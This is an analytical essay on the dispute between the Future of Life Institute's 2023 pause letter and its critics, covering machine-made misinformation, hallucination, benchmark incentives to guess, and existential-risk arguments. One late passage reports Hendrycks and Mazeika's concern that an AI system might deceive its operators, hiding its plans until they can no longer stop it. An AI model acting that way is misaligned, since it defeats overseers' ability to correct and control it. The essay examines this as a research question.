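The four quoted FLI's request for institutions to cope with the disruption AI would cause, especially to democracy, and rejected it. They didn't deny that democracy might suffer, but objected that FLI was asking society to adjust to whatever "a few privileged individuals" decided to build, when society could regulate what they build. They wrote that the race is not a fixed path on which "our only choice is how fast to run".

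The criticism that the letter treats the future as fixed is only partly fair to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Near the end of the letter, FLI wrote that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects and added, "We can do so here." It would have had no reason to write that if it thought the future was fixed. But a six-month pause does mainly affect speed. FLI expected laboratories to go on to more powerful systems once they and outside experts had agreed on safety rules, whereas the four questioned whether the companies should be setting the direction at all.

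FLI listed eugenics in a footnote as a potentially catastrophic technology. The four pointed out, also in a footnote, that eugenics is a real practice that has harmed people since the nineteenth century and still does. As with synthetic media, they objected that FLI treated an existing harm as a possible one.

The reply is weakest as an answer to the letter when the four discuss FLI's philosophy. They wrote that FLI is generally aligned with a future in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. The letter doesn't describe that future, whatever FLI's staff or donors may believe. FLI's third question was whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and it wanted the answer to be no. Even if everything the four say about longtermism is right, it has no bearing on whether machine-made propaganda is dangerous or whether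 a pause would reduce it.

### Did the letter address none of the ongoing harms?

The most serious charge in the reply is that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI systems. Taken literally, this is false. The four listed synthetic media among those harms, and two sentences earlier they had praised FLI for proposing a way to tell real media from synthetic. That proposal addresses one of the harms they listed, even if it turns out not to work.

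The charge is stronger for some of the three harms than for others. The four are right about the first, because FLI wrote nothing about the low-paid workers who filter a model's output or the writers and artists whose work companies used without asking. On the concentration of power, FLI objected to decisions by unelected tech leaders and asked for new regulators, which partly addresses the harm, but it didn't propose making the companies smaller or weaker. On synthetic media, FLI proposed watermarking, provenance and liability, and asked for more accurate systems.

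But "addresses" can also mean "does something about", and in that sense the charge mostly holds. The only immediate step FLI demanded was the pause, and FLI said in its published answers that this would not restrain any product already in use. The measures that could have affected existing products would have depended on companies and lawmakers acting later. The four cared about harm that was already happening, so they had good reason to judge the letter by its immediate effects.

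The reply also makes a more careful version of the complaint, which is easier to defend: "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations its writers agreed with. This concedes that the letter contains those recommendations and makes the dispute one about emphasis. It is also consistent with the letter's title and most of the coverage, which concerned the pause, while the request for watermarking was one item in a long list.

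Mitchell also objected mainly to the letter's emphasis. She told Reuters that FLI had treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and so asserted priorities and a narrative that benefit its supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She didn't mention false content in the comments Reuters printed. "Ignoring" is too strong for the same reason that "none" is, but her point about priorities still holds, since the letter would leave a reader thinking mostly about future systems.

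Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. This would matter even to someone who shared all of FLI's priorities, because nobody can check whether a laboratory has kept to an undefined limit. In response to the critics, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. That answers the accusation that FLI ignored present harms but not the complaint about its priorities, because someone can take both kinds of risk seriously and still treat only one as urgent.

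### What Bender has written since

Readers can check Bender's later writing to see whether she has changed her mind. According to her own list, she and Hanna published their Scientific American article on 11 August 2023, less than five months after the reply. The magazine reprinted it in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction", and the current online wording seems to include some later changes.

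The article says much more about false content than the reply does. Bender and Hanna called synthetic text a "noxious and insidious pollutant of our information ecosystem" when nothing shows that a machine produced it. They argued that readers may mistake it for reliable information, that it repeats and amplifies the bigotry in the training data, and that it sounds authoritative without citing real sources. They added that as more of it accumulates, it becomes harder to find trustworthy sources and "harder to trust them when we do". Some of FLI's signatories feared the same loss of trust.

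Bender and Hanna also argued more directly against talk of extinction. They said that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and that people who fear rogue machines rely on these reports. Their chief example was the "Sparks" paper on GPT-4, which FLI had cited as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans. The four had accused FLI of distracting people, and Bender and Hanna added that the distraction suited the companies because it led politicians to accept weak voluntary commitments about hypothetical threats.

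In 2024 Bender went further and treated the people promoting AI and the people warning about it as nearly the same. That March the venture capital firm SV Angel published an open letter, "Build AI for a Better Future", which OpenAI, Microsoft and Google signed. Bender parodied it and attributed it to "the 'AI Safety' crowd". Many people told her that she had confused the two groups. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter that accompanies her podcast, she answered that their rhetoric is "nearly indistinguishable" and that some people had signed both SV Angel's letter and FLI's. The overlap in signatories is weaker evidence of a shared view than she made it out to be, because several of FLI's signatories told the MIT students that they disagreed with much of what they had signed.

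In January 2026, Bender and Inie repeated the reply's argument almost step for step. They wrote that humanlike descriptions promote "misplaced trust" and "over-reliance" and protect developers from being held accountable for inaccurate or even deadly output. Their evidence included research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competence than terms such as "decision support systems". They returned to the subject in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in June.

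She also still regards warnings about extinction as a distraction. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that when the BBC asked her in the spring why AI companies describe their products as dangerous, she said the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

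Bender has become stricter about language. In the Scientific American article, she and Hanna called "AI" an ambiguous term that can name a field of research, a set of techniques or a marketing device. In her encyclopedia article, Bender still lists the research field among the term's uses, but insists that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She and Inie also object to saying that a chatbot "lied", because the word implies that the chatbot was trying to communicate. They reject saying that chatbots make "mistakes" or "make up" facts, because such humanlike descriptions mask how these systems differ from human thinking. By that standard, much ordinary writing about AI and misinformation is misleading, including some by people who agree with her about the harm.

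False content also gets less space in some of her recent work. None of the seven main headings in the encyclopedia article is about the information ecosystem. In a footnote, she says that chatbots are unsuitable as a way to get information, and calls this important but "orthogonal" to her point there about unpaid labour. The article is about the term "artificial intelligence" and its uses, so this may not mean much, but labour and power, the other two harms on the reply's list, each have a whole section.

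The same article describes some later work by two of her co-authors, Gebru and Mitchell. In 2024, Gebru and Émile Torres published a paper that traces the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people across a wide range of tasks, through longtermism and related movements to twentieth-century eugenics. It expands two sentences and a footnote in the reply into a full historical argument. Mitchell co-wrote a 2025 paper arguing that researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence as their "north-star goal". One of her co-authors on that paper, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had also complained about FLI's use of her work.

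Bender's clearest recent statement on adapting to AI was a reply to Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company. He had written that many of the faces people encounter will soon be "generative masks worn by AI agents", which companies will design to assist, educate and influence us, and that denying this makes it harder to prepare. This resembles the fear in FLI's first question. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) replied that people who oppose such products are neither afraid nor badly informed, and that they reject his premise that the products are inevitable. She didn't discuss whether generated faces would influence people. As in 2023, she objected to being told to prepare for something that companies could decide not to build and governments could regulate.

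## How Stochastic Parrots explains the harm of machine-made text

Most of the reply's argument about synthetic media dates from two years earlier, when Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models could be too big. They worried about the energy that training uses, the cost that shuts out poorer researchers, training data too large for anyone to document, and what happens when people mistake a machine's text for a person's words. The last worry bears most directly on false content, though even there they wrote more about bias than about falsehood, and the word "misinformation" doesn't appear in their discussion of risks and harms. But the mechanism they described applies to false statements as well as prejudiced ones.

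### From word forms to misplaced trust

Suppose a father asks a chatbot, "My ten-month-old has a cough. Can I give her honey?" The chatbot answers, "Yes. Half a teaspoon of honey before bed is a safe way to soothe a baby's cough." This answer is wrong and dangerous because honey can cause botulism, a rare but serious illness, in children under one.

The model produced that answer by joining word forms according to probability. Many web pages recommend honey for children's coughs, usually with a note that the child must be over one. "Honey", "cough" and "before bed" occur together so often that a sentence combining them is probable whatever the child's age. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model learns only from form, the words themselves, and has no access to meaning, the link between words and what people use them to talk about. On their account, the model has no intention to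 inform the father, no representation of the world to check the sentence against, and no idea of what he knows.

The father supplies the coherence by imagining a writer behind the words, as with the note about milk. He takes "a baby's cough" to mean that the writer noticed his daughter's age, and the lack of a warning to mean that none is needed. Both inferences would be reasonable if a nurse had written the answer.

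Bender and colleagues illustrated this with GPT-3's answers to questions about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The longest answer is a biography of the group's leader that includes dates, military postings and a seat in the Russian parliament. A reader who knows nothing about the man can't tell from the text whether any of it is true. Bender and colleagues printed it to show how coherent such text can seem and didn't discuss its accuracy.

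The father also assumes that someone is accountable for the advice. A nurse who told parents to give honey to babies could lose her job, which is one reason to trust nurses. But synthetic text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it". In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggested a way to tell real communicative intent from a system that merely steers a model's output towards a topic or style. Their test is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. An organisation could accept that responsibility without changing the model.

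As a result, readers trust fluent text more than they should. The evidence for this claim was thin in 2021. To support the point that fluency changes how accurate a translation seems, Bender and colleagues cited a 2018 pilot study by Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat on users' trust in imperfect machine translation. Otherwise they relied mostly on theories of how people communicate.

The claim in "Stochastic Parrots" that models have no access to meaning is the most contentious part of its account, but the rest does not depend on it. Even if a model contained some usable representation of infant digestion and still gave the wrong answer, the father would trust that answer for the same reasons.

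### Accidents and misuse

"Stochastic Parrots" describes a real case of accidental harm. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Readers believed the translation was what he meant. Bender and colleagues acknowledged that this was a short phrase, but they expected large models to make such errors harder to notice in longer passages, because fluent paragraphs would lack the cues that something had gone wrong.

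"Stochastic Parrots" treats deliberate misuse as a separate risk, which arises when the people deploying a model don't care whether its text is true. Its milder examples are services that write students' term papers and a GPT-3 bot that someone had deployed on Reddit. The serious one comes from Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute, who showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Every example McGuffie and Newhouse printed came from their first or second attempt at a prompt. An extremist group could fill its recruitment boards with such posts, making newcomers feel they are among many people who think alike.

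The newcomer would mainly be wrong about how many people are writing. He would be wrong about that even if every post were accurate, so a more accurate model wouldn't protect him. But McGuffie and Newhouse had shown only that a group could do this, and Bender and colleagues described it as a possibility, not something that had happened.

"Stochastic Parrots" also predicted that developers would collect machine-made text from the web and train later models on it, passing each generation's biases to the next. The paper made this point about stereotypes and abuse, but it would apply equally to false advice about honey. In a later talk, *Meaning making with artificial agents*, Bender (2024) distinguished effects on individuals from effects on the whole information ecosystem. The father's mistake is an individual effect, whereas bad advice that spreads through the web into new models would damage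 the ecosystem.

### Watermarking in the 2021 paper

Bender and colleagues wrote in their 2023 reply that they had already recommended provenance and watermarking in Stochastic Parrots, which is only partly right. Stochastic Parrots raises watermarking once, near the end, while considering the objection that its advice to back away from ever larger models might deprive disadvantaged groups of something useful, such as automatic captions for deaf people. The paper answers that there might be other ways to improve speech recognition. If large models did prove essential for it, researchers would have to limit the harm from synthetic text while keeping the captions. The paper then asks whether developers could build models whose text carries a detectable watermark, and whether policy could effectively regulate their use.

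"Stochastic Parrots" answers neither question, and it doesn't mention watermarking in its conclusion or among the recommendations in its abstract. The idea wasn't new, and the paper cites three earlier works, including a 2002 conference paper on watermarking natural language.

"Stochastic Parrots" urged developers to document training data thoroughly and to collect no more than they could document. Such documentation shows what went into a model, but it doesn't help a reader tell whether a model wrote a particular article.

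So the reply overstated what the paper had proposed, but not the concerns behind it. The paper's conclusion warned of extreme harms from applications built to mimic humans believably, and marking machine-made text is a natural response to that worry. Marking would most help the newcomer on the message board, if the recruiters used a model that marks its text. It would do little about stereotypes, which Bender and colleagues thought could cause harm whether or not readers knew the text came from an "AI".

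### Chatbots in place of search engines

When *Stochastic Parrots* came out, few people were asking language models for medical advice, but Google was already considering a future in which people would. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) examined three of Google's projects: a research paper on a search engine that would answer like an expert, a conversational model called LaMDA, and MUM, a system for complicated queries.

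Shah and Bender raised an objection to such systems that would apply even if every answer were true. People often search to learn what sources exist, compare them, and find out what they should have asked, and a single answer gives them little chance to do any of this.

Their clearest example is a person in the United States who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without realising that it depends on the caller's hospital or insurance plan. A librarian would ask about the plan, and a list of links would show that different organisations run different lines. A chatbot might just give a number. According to the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), this had happened to a friend of Bender's, who waited on hold for a long time before reaching a nurse who couldn't help. The number worked, so the problem in this case was missing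 context.

With an ordinary list of links, the father might see a children's hospital, a honey producer and a parents' forum, and he would know who was offering the advice. He could still choose the honey producer, and Shah and Bender complained that people who spread misinformation already manage to appear beside credible sources in search results.

A conversational answer also sounds final, so it can confirm a bad assumption in the question. In 2021, when asked for the ugliest language in India, Google's search engine named Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Google showed this in a text snippet, so presenting a single answer can do harm even without a chatbot. An answer that blends several sources also hides how far they agree. A false answer can be immediately dangerous. Shah and Bender borrowed the example of someone taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, who asks how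 many drinks he can have that evening.

They expected companies to go ahead anyway, so they wanted companies to tell users about a system's limits, its sources and biases, and the commercial interests that shape its results. They also wanted regulation to protect the public.

Some of their pessimism about the technology is out of date. They thought a chatbot would need "science-fiction level advances in technology" to replace the human specialist in the advice-nurse case, but chatbots can now ask which plan a caller has, search the web and link to what they find. Their objection to the format has held up better. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), they were still worried that the field was adopting the technology without enough study of how people would use it.

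### Why models state falsehoods

A better chatbot would have given the father the right answer about honey, and companies have worked hard to build one by connecting models to web search and training them to be accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which search reduced false statements, and others in which training on human feedback reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The paper also describes asking models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, went through the letters and correctly answered 1.

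Other errors persisted. In May 2025 the team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Without web search, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave the wrong title and year for his doctoral dissertation. These examples don't show how often the models were wrong overall, and newer models have since replaced them. The explanation for the errors is more useful because it doesn't depend on a particular model.

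Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that it would produce falsehoods even if that text contained none, because producing valid statements is in a sense harder than recognising them. To prove this, they use the model as a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. They then derive the bound

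$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements the judge gets wrong when half are valid and half are random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$, which is typically small after this stage, measures poor calibration. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If someone's birthday isn't in the training data, the judge can do little better than chance, and almost any date the model gives will be wrong.

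The same reasoning gives a rough forecast of a model's errors. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to state falsehoods about at least 20% of birthdays after this stage of training. Models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear in many documents, such as Einstein's birthday.

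This supports part of *Stochastic Parrots*, since a model produces true and false sentences by the same process and can produce false ones without malfunctioning. But it counts against Emily Bender's (2024) stronger claim, in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, that when chatbots built on language models give a correct answer, "this is just by chance". If that were so, they would do no better on Einstein's birthday than on Kalai's. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also reviews evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Many health pages warn against giving honey to babies, so a recent model would probably get the father's question right. He would be at more risk with a question that few pages answer.

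If a model carries signals of uncertainty, developers could in principle train it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine worked this way and the tenth gave uncertain answers only partial credit. The tests also don't reward requests for clarification, so a chatbot would get no credit for asking about the caller's medical plan.

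They propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the test would state in its instructions. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a guess earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$, a mistake costs nine points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then lose three points on average by answering, so it would do better to abstain.

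Human ratings have a similar effect to the tests. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate a model's answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. If so, the weakness for fluent text that Bender and her co-authors described in readers also affects how companies train the models.

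Researchers disagree about whether language models could ever avoid falsehoods completely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on every input. Kalai and colleagues object that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never state a falsehood if it responded "I don't know" to every question those couldn't answer. The two positions may be compatible, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a failure, which seems to include "I don't know".

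Kalai and two of the three people who wrote the paper with him worked at OpenAI. Their theorems don't depend on their employer, but putting so much of the blame on public tests is convenient for the company. OpenAI could release a model that abstains more often and scores worse on them.

### Bender's answer to greater accuracy

Bender argued in her 2024 newsletter that a system that is right 95% of the time is "arguably more dangerous" than one that is right half the time, because people will trust it more and probably be less able to catch the remaining errors.

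For a single question, this requires the strong assumption that users catch more than nine in ten of the worse chatbot's wrong answers. It gives 50 wrong answers in 100, while the better one misleads people only 5 times in 100 even if nobody checks it. Users might catch that many if the worse chatbot were so bad that they hardly believed anything it produced. The claim is more plausible for total harm. If people ask the better chatbot twenty times as many questions, it will give twice as many wrong answers as the worse one. But it will also give 38 times as many right ones, and some of those people would otherwise have asked a less reliable source.

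Kalai's analysis supports Bender's case with an argument she didn't make. As models improve, errors should become rare first for facts repeated on many pages and last longest for facts found on very few, which readers will find hardest to check.

Bender also responded to the suggestion that companies can solve the problem by having a model search the web and summarise what it finds. She said the summary is still synthetic text, which can add things that aren't in the sources or leave out something critical, and that its presence discourages people from opening the links. Kalai and colleagues agree that search doesn't solve the problem, but their reason is that guessing still improves a model's score on the usual tests when a search finds nothing definite.

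Bender thinks even a chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to find information, because its users would stop learning which sources to rely on. The father would get the correct answer about honey, but he wouldn't discover that the children's hospital has a good website or meet other parents on the forum. This is a real loss, but it is a different harm from misinformation, and a parent with a sick baby might reasonably prefer the quick, correct answer.

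### Power, fluency and deployment

Model size is in the paper's title and matters to its argument, though Bender's remark that the risks in the paper had never been about "too powerful AI" is true if "powerful" means intelligent or hard to control. Older models predicted each word from the few words before it. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that uses only the previous two words has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". Readers notice errors like that. Bender and colleagues thought the newer, larger models were riskier partly because their text seems coherent over whole paragraphs.

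Greater power has made language models' text fluent enough to mislead, but it can also make the text more accurate. For a recruiter who wants to invent a crowd of supporters, greater power is simply an advantage.

Fluent text makes the harm possible, but whether it happens depends largely on how a model is used. "Stochastic Parrots" was willing to keep large models for speech recognition, where they help transcribe what a person said. It also described users who ask a model for something like tax-avoidance advice, know that the answer isn't credible, and use it only as a clue for further searching. The same model could mislead someone if a company offered it as a source of medical advice.

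This account partly supports a halt on larger models, which is close to what FLI wanted. Bender and colleagues had asked whether the field or the public needed ever larger models, and had urged researchers to consider the costs before building them. But they thought GPT-3 was already fluent enough to mislead people, so a limit set above GPT-4 would have come at least one model too late to prevent the harm they described.

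## How the letter's other sources explain the harm of false content

Three more works in the first footnote of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter discuss false content in some detail: a catalogue of the risks of language models, a paper arguing that AI already in use could make an existential catastrophe more likely, and a guide to analysing existential risk from AI. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which FLI cited in the third footnote as evidence of the model's abilities, also has a section on disinformation. These works come from both sides of the dispute between researchers who focus on present harms and those who focus on existential risk, but they describe the harm of false content in similar ways.

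### Error and intent in DeepMind's catalogue

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at DeepMind, described 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* and sorted them into six areas. Misinformation is its own area, while disinformation falls under malicious uses, along with scams, cyberattacks and surveillance. The two areas differ in whether someone intends to do harm.

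"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" labels misinformation an "observed" risk and disinformation an "anticipated" one that needs further analysis. Its evidence of misinformation includes a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. It answered, "I think you should." No real patient took part, so "observed" can mean only that testers saw a model give a dangerous answer, not that they saw anyone harmed by it.

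"Anticipated" was a fair label for disinformation, even though some of the examples had already happened. Automated submissions overwhelmed a US government consultation on net neutrality in 2017, but this was three years before GPT-3 existed. A college student later used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it. The student showed that the model could fool readers but wasn't running a propaganda campaign. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review that started from a later version of this catalogue, lists both risks as observed.

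Weidinger and colleagues thought the biggest danger from disinformation was arguably the false majority, in which one person uses many fake voices to make an opinion look common. The extremist recruiters in "Stochastic Parrots" would use the same tactic. The team was less sure that models would lower the cost of disinformation, since some experts expected hiring people to remain cheaper. They also thought disinformation might shift from a few viral items to a personal conversation with each target.

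They argued, earlier than Kalai and colleagues, that a model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones by accident. They added that the truth of a sentence like "Obama is president" depends on when somebody says it, which the words alone don't show. They concluded that making models larger would not fully solve the problem.

One concern in these sources is that a model may present a majority opinion as a fact, which is close to the reply's complaint that synthetic media "reproduces systems of oppression". If people passed on their account of an event mainly by word of mouth, or a censor removed it, the account will be rare in the training data, so the model will be less likely to repeat it even if it is true.

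Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities they expected to be several years away. Their catalogue is therefore as awkward a fit for FLI's sentence about "human-competitive intelligence" as Dori-Hacohen said her own paper was.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-4

For the safety analysis in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to help look for dangerous abilities. OpenAI concluded from this testing that GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially when a human editor worked with it. When a tester asked how to get two factions of a group to disagree, the model gave plausible suggestions. Given personal information about a target, it wrote realistic messages to that person. It could also write text in several languages in favour of autocratic governments.

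The safety analysis supports the propaganda question more directly than anything FLI cited there. FLI's staff knew about the analysis by the end of March, because Akhil (2023) covered it in the same issue of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* as the letter. But its finding is about what the model can write, not how that writing affects readers. It rests on the judgement of testers, many of whom worked with an early version that had few safety measures. For evidence about readers, OpenAI relied on studies of GPT-3, whose appeals on political issues had been nearly as effective as those written by people.

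OpenAI added that a model's false statements could make it less useful to propagandists where reliability matters. To slander a mayor convincingly, for example, a campaigner needs to get the mayor's age, job and voting record right. The more accurate systems that FLI asked for might therefore be more useful to the campaigner.

Like DeepMind's researchers, OpenAI separated disinformation from misinformation by intent. But it warned that a profusion of false information, whether from deliberate lies, bias or hallucinations, could "cast doubt on the whole information environment". This doubt helps people with something to hide. For example, a minister recorded taking a bribe can say that the recording is fake, and his claim becomes more believable as fakes become more common. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". "Propaganda" and "untruth"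 both make people lose trust, which is a better reason for putting them in the same sentence than FLI gave.

The company also warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find a model right about familiar subjects learn to trust it. Bender made a similar claim in 2024. Weidinger and colleagues had written in 2021 that a model that is right 99% of the time is arguably a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely heavily on the more accurate one.

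Their version is easier to defend than Bender's because it accounts for what people use the model for. Someone who would ask a bad chatbot only for birthday rhymes might ask a good one how much medicine to give a child, and one wrong dose is worse than fifty bad rhymes. It would take evidence beyond this argument to show whether people's questions become that much more serious as models improve.

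### False content as an existential risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) tried to connect research on present harms with research on existential risk. Benjamin Bucknall worked on the paper as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen studies threats to the information ecosystem. They took the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose standard example is a war between great powers. Such a war might not end civilisation by itself, but it could push the countries involved to build or use weapons that would.

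Their argument about false content begins with the problem Moshe Vardi described to the MIT students, which is that companies choose what people see online to make a profit. Content that makes people angry holds their attention well, and people also see more and more of what they already believe, so they move further apart. Propagandists can exploit these divisions, and synthetic media gives them more convincing fakes. A divided and badly informed public then finds it harder to agree on what is happening and what to do about it, and its elected representatives become less willing to compromise. This makes the response worse in a crisis whose outcome depends on what millions of people do.

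Suppose a deadly new virus appears and scientists quickly develop a vaccine that would end the outbreak if most people took it. If a third of people believe a false rumour that the vaccine causes infertility, the virus keeps spreading because the rumour has removed one of the defences against it. The health ministry's denials won't help if those people also distrust the ministry.

Let $C$ be an existential catastrophe and $F$ a badly damaged information ecosystem. $F$ is a risk factor if

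$$P(C \mid F) > P(C \mid \neg F),$$

where $P(C \mid F)$ is the probability of the catastrophe when the information ecosystem is damaged and $P(C \mid \neg F)$ is its probability when it isn't. The inequality is necessary for the argument but doesn't establish cause. Storms are more likely when a barometer is falling, but nobody can prevent one by holding the needle still. Likewise, a war could both damage the information ecosystem and make a catastrophe more likely, without the damage contributing anything. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen need the stronger claim that repairing the information ecosystem would lower the risk.

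The following numbers are all invented, and serve only to show how the argument works. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic bad enough to end civilisation if the world fails to contain it. With a healthy information ecosystem, the world fails 10% of the time, and with a damaged one, 15% of the time. Then

$$P(C \mid \neg F) = 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.0010, \qquad P(C \mid F) = 0.01 \times 0.15 = 0.0015.$$

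The damage raises the risk by half, but in absolute terms it adds only 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. AI would be responsible for just part of that. If AI raises the probability of serious damage to the information ecosystem from 40% to 50%, the risk it adds is

$$\Delta P(C) = \Delta P(F) \times \big[P(C \mid F) - P(C \mid \neg F)\big] = 0.10 \times 0.0005 = 0.00005,$$

or 1 in 20,000.

A longtermist would still take this seriously, and it isn't negligible for people who care only about the present. If the catastrophe killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, a 1 in 20,000 chance of it would mean 400,000 expected deaths. The same weakness would make smaller pandemics worse, and those are much more likely. Someone could therefore accept nearly all of the argument and act on it without thinking about extinction.

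### Which links have evidence

The evidence gets weaker with each step of the argument. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen best support the claim that people use AI-driven platforms to spread false content. They cite the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election, which describes how Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to build large groups of like-minded users and gradually prepare them for disinformation. This is evidence of a campaign, but not of how many people changed their minds or votes.

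They cite many works on polarisation to support the claim that false content weakens collective judgement, but they say only that social media and its AI have "arguably" driven the loss of shared understanding in the US and other countries. A paper they cite from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* argues that small choices about algorithms may be changing how people find information and make decisions, in ways nobody has yet determined.

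Pandemics are the clearest example of weak judgement leading to a worse response. During COVID-19, misinformation and conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely on social media, while governments depended on the public to wear masks, stay at home and get vaccinated. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen didn't estimate how many infections or deaths the false content caused. They also point out that some of those thought to be doing the most damage to the climate have long spread misinformation about climate change. This supports the idea that falsehood can delay a response, but also shows that a great deal of harm is possible without AI.

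Nuclear war is the weakest of the three cases. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen name it alongside pandemics and climate change as a danger that the public's collective action can affect. But they discuss nuclear weapons in terms of cybersecurity and rivalry between states, and their diagram of causes has no direct line from social media to nuclear war. In a nuclear crisis, a few leaders may have to decide within minutes, so a false report that reaches a president matters more than what millions of voters believe.

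No one has ever observed the last step, from a bad response to the permanent ruin of humanity. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered their argument as a hypothesis and called any comparison of the sizes of the risks "speculative at best". They also left out most of the ways AI might help people respond to a crisis. Their preliminary view was that AI's effect on relations between states deserved particular attention, because it bears on five of the six sources of existential risk they considered.

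### Dori-Hacohen's objection to the letter

Dori-Hacohen complained to Reuters that AI doesn't need to reach human level to worsen these dangers, which follows directly from this paper. She and Bucknall put the most blame on the programs that rank posts and search results, which companies had been using for years.

Read alongside the paper, her remark that it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign the letter is also more than a charge of hypocrisy. As the owner of Twitter, he controlled the kind of system that the paper puts near the start of the path to catastrophe. Twitter's planned fees for research data would also make it harder to test the weaker steps in her argument.

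She also told Reuters that some very important risks are not existential and don't get the same "Hollywood-level attention". This is in slight tension with the paper, which argues for acting on present harms partly because they could contribute to extinction. But the paper says that this risk comes "over and above" the harm to present society, so she was not claiming that false content matters only if it might contribute to extinction.

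### Persuasive machines and dishonest ones

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) included false content among eight speculative hazards in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, alongside AI weapons and power-seeking machines. They called it "eroded epistemics", meaning that people become worse at reasoning and at knowing what is true. It could result from a "deluge of misinformation", which is close to FLI's flood, or from extremely persuasive AI systems. They expected personalized disinformation campaigns and arguments that inflame crowds, and feared that these would "undermine collective decision-making", which is also the middle step in the risk-factor argument.

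Of the works discussed here, theirs best supports FLI's decision to mention propaganda in a letter about more powerful systems. They wrote that building stronger and stronger AI "at least amplifies existing risks", such as disinformation at scale. They presented this as clear but offered no data. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, also stood by the letter when Reuters asked him about it, saying it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

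Hendrycks and Mazeika also worried that an AI system might deceive its operators, hiding its plans until they could no longer stop it. The reply doesn't discuss this kind of falsehood. To address it, Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted research on "honest AI", which would state only what it holds to be true. Bender would reject the premise, since in her view a language model doesn't hold anything to be true. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense, a chatbot that gives a parent bad advice about honey would be dishonest only if it somehow represented the right answer and gave the wrong one anyway.

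They divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advised safety researchers to work on the last two. They argued that greater accuracy also makes a system more capable in general, which can hasten other dangers. By that reasoning, FLI's request for more accurate systems conflicts with its wish to slow the race.

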